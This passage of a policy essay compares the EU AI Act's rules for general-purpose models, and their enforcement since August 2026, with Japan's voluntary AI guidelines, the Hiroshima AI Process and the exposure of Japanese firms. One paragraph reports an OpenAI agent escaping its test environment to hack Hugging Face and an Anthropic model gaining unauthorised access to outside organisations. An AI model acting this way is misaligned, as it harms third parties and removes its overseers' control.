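An earlier draft of the guidelines was much stricter. It set the general-purpose threshold at 10²² FLOP and treated a company that modified a model as a provider if the modification used more than a third of that amount, so the company in the example would have been a provider in any case. Kazuhiro Yoshinaga of NEC welcomed the draft's clarity but worried about models just under the systemic-risk threshold. He put Meta's Llama 3 70B at nearly 80% of that threshold, and feared that a company that modified such a model enough to cross it could become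 responsible for the entire model.

The final rule largely resolves this concern. Taking a model from 80% of the compute threshold to 100% adds a quarter of its original compute. This is below the rule's one-third cutoff, so the company would not normally become a provider at all.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties briefly, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how to meet them. The Code's transparency chapter includes a documentation form, and its copyright chapter tells developers not to collect data from websites that persistently infringe copyright. The safety and security chapter, which is for models with systemic risk, requires a written framework for managing the risks and a report on each model for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

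Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the guidelines, only formal European standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and these do not yet exist for general-purpose models. Furukawa's slides incorrectly say that following the Code also creates this presumption. Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University told a July 2025 webinar that following the Code does not automatically satisfy the Act. It is still a "straightforward way of demonstrating compliance", and the Commission may count it in a company's favour when setting a fine.

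A company can refuse to sign the EU's code, as Meta announced in July 2025 that it would. It then has to show the AI Office how it complies by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and is likely to face more questions. Japan's intellectual property code works similarly, but a company that rejects the EU's code still has to meet the legal duties behind it, so its explanation has to satisfy a regulator that can fine it.

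The Code is a compromise that some people on each side dislike. According to Tokyo College's report on the July webinar, American companies complained that drafts went beyond the Act. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, objected that lobbying by large technology companies had led to major late changes. Whistleblower protection, once a separate commitment, became only an example of good practice in the final text.

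Furukawa tried filling in the documentation form and found it manageable, since most answers need only a few hundred characters. He thought the copyright rules were harder, because a company that gathered its data lawfully in Japan might have to retrain its model for the EU. He expected start-ups to struggle with the safety chapter. This suggests that Japan could ask for documentation without much risk of scaring companies away from AI, and that the safety duties are better suited to a few large developers.

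### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model recalled from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) puts the number of recipients at more than thirty. Some questions were about safety and others about copyright, especially for companies that had not published training summaries.

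The safety questions became urgent that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent requests to both companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

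Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers accidents that happen while a model is being tested. It may not, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that companies use only for research and development before putting them on the market. If so, the Act would miss some of the events that its systemic-risk rules seem meant to cover.

On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its steps since then have been more modest. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to go further, with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The Future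 of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, had campaigned for the chapter.

The detailed procedure for fines was still a draft in October, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). So it is too early to know whether the threat of fines makes models safer. The Commission's powers have at least let it demand answers when it found voluntary disclosure inadequate.

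### Japan's rules for advanced models

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business have a section on "advanced AI systems", described as the most advanced systems, including cutting-edge foundation models and generative AI. The section adopts the principles of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on advanced AI, and directs developers to that process's code of conduct. The guidelines give no compute threshold, so companies judge for themselves whether their models are advanced enough. This wording won't go out of date as quickly as a number, but companies near the boundary have less certainty.

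Readers can compare the EU's duties one by one with the outline of version 1.2 by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry.

| Subject | EU AI Act | Japan's guidelines and the G7 principles they adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Must keep it and give it to authorities on request | Should document development, data collection and algorithms |
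| Information for companies that build on the model | Must provide it | Should explain risks, safety measures and possible changes in quality |
| Copyright | Must have a policy for complying with EU law | Should handle protected material lawfully and take suitable safeguards |
| Training content | Must publish a summary | Should give reasonable information on how they collect data |
| Testing and reducing risk | Must do both for models with systemic risk | Should identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release |
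| Serious incidents | Must report them for models with systemic risk | Should "work towards" sharing information and reporting |
| Security | Must protect models with systemic risk and their infrastructure | Should invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders |
| Penalties | Fines, and possible recall of a model | None |

Japan and the EU cover nearly the same subjects, which is partly why Yoshinaga finds the EU chapter useful to study. They differ more in how exact the duties are and in what happens if a company ignores them. The Japanese text on training content is especially general. The government goes further in its non-binding code on intellectual property, where it urges companies to disclose training data.

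Japan also set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The institute has published guides to evaluating AI safety and to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. These guides can help developers run the tests that the guidelines recommend, but do not require them to do so.

ABEJA, Furukawa's employer, offers a Japanese-language model for free. At the July 2025 webinar, Furukawa said that the company does not aim the model at the EU and so does not carry out the kind of risk assessment in the EU's code. He said that users should deal with the risks themselves, and that ABEJA also takes its own safety measures. The model may not be powerful enough to need the full assessment, but under Japan's approach ABEJA decides whether it does.

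Japan's changes in 2025 and 2026 did not add an equivalent of the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI. The government now plans to add penalties to the AI Promotion Act, which could narrow the difference, depending on which duties they enforce.

### Kudo's case for a law on serious incidents

At the 2024 webinar, Kudo made one exception to her preference for sector laws. She thought companies and authorities had no adequate framework for sharing information about serious incidents involving general-purpose or advanced models. If Japan created one, she said, it should do so by law. She argued that under the rule of law, a government that expects companies to hand over such information should have a legal basis for it.

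Yoshinaga's account of why guidelines work gives another reason to make incident reporting a legal duty. Companies that follow guidelines to protect their reputation have an incentive not to report incidents, because doing so may damage it. A legal duty would apply to their competitors too, and could keep reports confidential. The AI Office's experience with OpenAI and Anthropic also supports Kudo, since what the companies volunteered did not satisfy the regulator.

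Such a law would be hard to draft. In slides on the EU's draft code, Kudo noted that most serious incidents probably happen in the applications that companies build on a model, and that the draft did not make clear what those companies had to report. A Japanese law that covered only model developers would miss many incidents, but covering every application could burden thousands of small firms. The law could start with the most serious harms and require application makers to report them to the model's developer, who would report to the government.

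This would be much narrower than a comprehensive AI law and would fit Yoshinaga's preference for binding rules where there is a specific need. Yoshinaga also says Japan should regulate if companies' conduct causes actual harm, and this would make the government more likely to hear about that harm.

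## Interoperability and what the EU law means for Japanese firms

Interoperability is the degree to which a company's work to comply with one country's AI rules also helps it comply with another's. According to Tokyo College, Akiko Murakami, executive director of Japan's AI Safety Institute, told the December 2024 webinar that separate rules in each country would mean significant costs for companies, so it helps to find what the rules have in common.

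In the 2024 article, Yoshinaga argues that countries differ too much in their circumstances and technology to agree on binding global rules, and can agree only on broad principles. They already endorse much the same principles, such as safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing technical standards, and national AI safety institutes are working together on how to test AI. Yoshinaga adds that whether a country uses hard or soft law "doesn't matter much", because the two are becoming similar.

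This gradual approach, which the 2025 commentary calls "incremental convergence", depends on countries wanting to converge. When a webinar attendee asked what to do about those that don't, Yoshinaga said one can only try to build consensus in bodies such as the G7, the OECD and the United Nations.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Yoshinaga's main example is the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched in May 2023 as chair of the G7. That October the G7 published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Both are voluntary, and countries can put them into practice through laws or guidelines.

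In May 2024 Japan started a Friends Group open to governments both inside and outside the G7. It had 53 members in June 2024, including the EU, and 58 in October 2025. By March 2026 it had 66 members and 38 partner organisations, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Joining commits a government to little. The ministry describes members as supporting "the spirit" of the process, and the action plan they agreed on in Tokyo in March 2026 is voluntary.

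Developers can also report on how they follow the code of conduct, using a questionnaire on the OECD's website. Nineteen organisations published the first reports in 2025, and the OECD began piloting a revised questionnaire in March 2026. The reports make companies' practices easier to compare, but each company writes its own. The process has so far attracted many more governments than developers willing to report.

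### What agreement on fairness leaves undone

Countries can make their rules more interoperable by sharing principles, using the same technical standards, or accepting each other's compliance checks (mutual recognition). Yoshinaga's evidence is mostly about shared principles, which save companies the least work of the three.

Suppose a Tokyo company sells software that ranks job applicants. Japan's guidelines and the EU AI Act both expect it to avoid unfair bias, but fairness can mean different things. Suppose also that 100 younger and 100 older people apply, and that 50 of the younger and 30 of the older applicants are qualified. If the software invites 40 from each group, both groups have the same chance of an interview, but at least ten qualified younger applicants are not invited. If it invites exactly the 80 qualified applicants, the younger group has a higher chance of an interview.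 Two companies could choose differently and both say that their software is fair.

The EU AI Act doesn't settle which measure is right either. But from December 2027 it will require the company to examine its data for bias, document the results and complete a conformity assessment before selling the software in the EU. The table shows how far careful work under Japan's guidelines would help the company meet these requirements.

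| EU requirement for the hiring tool | Use of work done in Japan |
|---|---|
| Risk management and data governance | Tests and records can be reused, but may need more detail |
| Human oversight and information for employers | Existing designs and manuals can be adapted |
| Automatic record-keeping | The product may need changes if it keeps no suitable logs |
| Conformity assessment and signed EU declaration | Existing evidence helps, but the company must still do both |
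| CE marking and registration in the EU database | New |
| Authorised representative in the EU | New |

Technical standards could save more work. Following an officially recognised European standard creates a presumption of compliance, but holding an ISO certificate alone does not. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages AI, whereas the conformity assessment covers a particular product. But European standards bodies can adopt ISO standards, and a Japanese company could then do much of the work once for both markets.

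These standards were late, which helped delay the high-risk rules. At the July 2025 webinar, Naohiro Furukawa of ABEJA said he had heard that practical problems made drafting difficult.

Mutual recognition would save the most, but nothing in the Hiroshima AI Process creates it. The EU and Japan did something similar for personal data in 2019, when they recognised each other's data protection as adequate so that companies could transfer data between them more easily. But both sides had binding data protection laws with similar content. It is harder to see how the EU could accept compliance with voluntary guidelines as equivalent to compliance with a law, since no Japanese authority checks whether companies follow the guidelines.

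The AI Act allows testing bodies outside the EU to carry out third-party assessments if their country has an agreement with the EU. This would not help the maker of the hiring tool, because it assesses its own product.

Yoshinaga is therefore right that hard and soft law are becoming more alike in content, but the difference between them still matters a great deal to a company deciding whether it can sell a product.

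### Iida's doubts

At the May 2025 webinar, Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry was more doubtful about whether the AI Act and the Hiroshima AI Process were interoperable, though he said the EU had taken an active part in recent G7 talks on the process. According to Tokyo College, he suggested that the people involved might interpret the matter differently. He also said that in his personal view the Act contains many excessive elements.

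Iida didn't name a particular conflict between the two texts, and their general aims don't obviously conflict. The more likely problem is that a company could follow the G7 code and still not meet the Act's requirements. By July, Iida had softened his position, saying that Japan should not reject everything in the Act and might learn from parts of it, while paying attention to consistency with the Hiroshima AI Process. He also wanted closer talks with the EU's AI Office.

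### A binding treaty on AI

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence seems to contradict Yoshinaga's claim that countries can agree only through soft law, because it is legally binding on the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Japan took part in the negotiations as an observer and signed the treaty on 11 February 2025 (Council of Europe, 2025).

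Japan has signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence but is not yet bound by it. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the EU has ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

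The convention also leaves countries a lot of freedom. According to a summary by Japan's foreign ministry, it applies directly to public bodies and to private parties acting for them. For other private companies, a country can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The EU has declared that it will use the AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Japan could try to do the same as Ukraine with its guidelines and sector laws, though it would still have to provide effective remedies for human rights violations and a body to oversee compliance.

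The treaty makes broad principles binding, which contradicts the 2024 article's assumption that agreement on principles has to be soft law. It fits better with the 2025 commentary, where Yoshinaga says only that binding global rules "remain unlikely". The negotiators got a binding text by keeping it general and letting countries decide how to deal with companies. But few countries have signed it, China is not among them, and it would not exempt a Japanese company from any part of an EU conformity assessment.

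### When the EU law applies in Japan

At the December 2024 webinar, Yoshinaga warned Japanese companies about two parts of Article 2 of the Act. The first, Article 2(1)(a), covers providers that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company in Osaka that sells hiring software to French employers is covered even if it has no office in Europe.

Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their AI system's output is used in the EU. If a recruitment agency in Tokyo uses AI to rank candidates and sends the shortlist to an employer in Lyon, the Act could apply to the agency even though it has sold no software in the EU. The article refers to output that "is used" in the EU, but a recital refers to output intended for use there. This makes it unclear whether the Act covers a company that doesn't know a customer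 has forwarded its results to Europe.

The Act may affect companies outside its direct reach through their contracts. In his half of the December 2024 slides, Furukawa used the example of a Japanese developer that builds a high-risk system for a client. The client may ask it to document the data, build in logging and meet accuracy requirements. A client that provides a general-purpose model may need similar help with its documentation. Furukawa advised developers to estimate the hours and cost of this work in advance, because a developer that agreed to a fixed price could otherwise have to pay for its client's compliance.

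### How large the fines can be

According to Yoshinaga's slides, the maximum fine for using or selling prohibited AI is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking most of the other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency, is €15 million or 3%, again whichever is higher.

Yoshinaga reads "turnover" as the whole company's, because the text doesn't limit it to AI. She suggested that legislators chose this because AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the limits are therefore:

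- prohibited AI: 7% of €2 billion, or €140 million
- most other breaches: 3% of €2 billion, or €60 million

If this company earns only €10 million a year from its hiring software, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is six times that revenue. The actual fine could be lower, since authorities must take into account how serious the breach was. Still, a large Japanese company with a small AI business in Europe might reasonably decide that the business isn't worth the risk.

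Start-ups face much smaller limits because the Act applies the lower of the two figures to small and medium-sized companies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000 for prohibited AI and €60,000 for most other breaches. For such a company, the cost of the paperwork may matter more than the fine.

### ABEJA and NTT

Two companies at the July 2025 webinar had reached different conclusions about the Act. ABEJA had decided that the law did not apply to it, and Toshiya Jitsuzumi of Chuo University asked how the company knew that its services were not aimed at the EU.

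Furukawa replied that there was no clear definition yet, so ABEJA used the approach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. According to Tokyo College's report on the event, he thought the AI Act would not apply to ABEJA even if some EU citizen did use one of its services. His reasons were that ABEJA has no office in the EU and offers its services only in Japanese, which is not an official language anywhere in the EU. Customers also can't start using the services online, but must first discuss their needs and get a quote.

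This reading is sensible for Article 2(1)(a) but less so for Article 2(1)(c), because the GDPR has no equivalent rule about output. If a Japanese client used ABEJA's system to screen applicants for its German subsidiary, the language of the service would not matter much.

ABEJA's free language model raises another difficulty because anyone in Europe might download it. Under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, published ten days before the webinar, a developer can stay off the EU market by clearly excluding distribution and use there. Stating this exclusion in the licence would be safer than relying on the model's language to deter European users.

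NTT, the telecoms company, does business in Europe and cannot take the same position. Muneki Nemoto, who manages AI risk for the whole group, said NTT has a chief AI officer and people responsible for AI risk in its companies. They classify each project as prohibited, high-risk or limited-risk, using the same definitions worldwide. If a group company wants to offer or fine-tune a general-purpose model for the EU, NTT treats the project as high-risk and the company must report it to the holding company. Nemoto said the size of the EU's fines was a reason for this.

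NTT has adopted categories much like the EU's for its projects everywhere, but it tries to block access from the EU to services not meant for use there. It keeps its checklists short, because hundreds of questions for every project would be unworkable.

### How far the EU's rules will spread

NTT's worldwide categories are a small example of the Brussels effect, in which foreign companies and governments adopt EU rules. The GDPR is the usual example, and in August 2024 Yoshinaga expected the AI Act to have a similar effect. By the December webinar, her slides had a question mark after "Brussels effect" in the title, and she predicted a weaker effect than the GDPR's because "AI startups will ultimately move to where development is easiest for them".

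A start-up that moved would still be subject to the Act if it sold its product in the EU. To avoid the Act, it would also have to give up European customers, or at least delay serving them. Some start-ups may do so, and ABEJA shows that a company can build a business on its home market. But this is a reason to expect fewer products in Europe as well as a weaker Brussels effect.

A better argument for Yoshinaga's prediction is that almost every company with customers in the EU handles personal data, but far fewer sell high-risk AI. Furukawa, who reviews all the AI systems of the companies he advises, said in July 2025 that he found few high-risk ones.

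The other panellists in December 2024 expected the EU AI Act to have some influence. Furukawa agreed with Yoshinaga but warned that the Act would still affect Japanese companies. Jitsuzumi thought other countries might use it as a model for minimum rules or for government purchasing. Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University, who sat on the government's study group on AI regulation, said she was watching the EU with interoperability in mind as Japan designed its own system.

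Events since then give some support to both sides. In the 2024 article, Yoshinaga named Canada, South Korea and Brazil as countries with bills for comprehensive AI laws. Canada's bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act two weeks after the webinar, and the law took effect in January 2026. Like the EU AI Act, it sets special duties for AI in sensitive areas, including hiring, and requires labels on AI-generated content. But it has no list of banned uses, and its maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

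South Korea's law shows that a neighbour of Japan with a strong technology industry was willing to pass a general AI law. It is weaker evidence of a Brussels effect, because similar concerns could have led South Korea to similar rules without the EU's influence. If South Korea did borrow from the EU, it left out the heavy fines that make companies worry about the EU law.

Japan has borrowed from the EU AI Act in an even milder form. Yoshinaga's commentary lists the Act among the sources for the AI Guidelines for Business, so European ideas reach Japanese companies as recommendations. This fits both Jitsuzumi's view of the Act's influence and Yoshinaga's view of the kind of law that suits Japan.

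Because the EU has delayed its high-risk rules, other governments cannot yet see whether they prevent harm, and companies have had less reason to adopt them worldwide. South Korea's duties for sensitive uses took effect almost two years before the EU's high-risk rules are due to apply. More than 100 companies, including NEC and Samsung, had signed the EU's voluntary AI Pact by September 2024, but a pledge is a much smaller commitment than redesigning products. Yoshinaga's prediction looks right so far, though the delays explain this at least as well as start-ups moving abroad.

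### Taking part in drafting

The panellists at the University of Tokyo webinars repeatedly urged Japanese companies to help shape the EU's detailed rules, but few had done so. About 1,000 people took part in drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and Kudo counted roughly three from Japan: herself, Jitsuzumi and Nemoto. In an earlier EU survey, Jitsuzumi had sent the only reply from Japan and found only one other from Asia, which came from India.

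Even this small group seems to have had some influence. Japanese experts asked the EU to clarify when a company that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider. The drafters of the Code said this was outside their task, but the Commission then took up the question in its guidelines. Nemoto said the Code also reflected comments on relief for small companies. His concerns about measuring risk by training compute did not get through, partly because the consultation form had no space for general comments. Others probably raised some of the same points, so it's hard to say how much Japan contributed to the changes.

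Jitsuzumi openly told companies to seek rules that favour Japanese business. That is a fair aim for a company, but regulators also need to hear from people affected by AI systems, such as job applicants.

The next opportunity is the technical standards for high-risk AI. Furukawa's slides list ten subjects for them, including data governance, human oversight and accuracy. Japan has no vote in the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, but these bodies can adopt standards from ISO, where Japan does have a vote. A Japanese expert on the ISO committee for data quality or bias testing could help the maker of the hiring tool more than another international statement on fairness.
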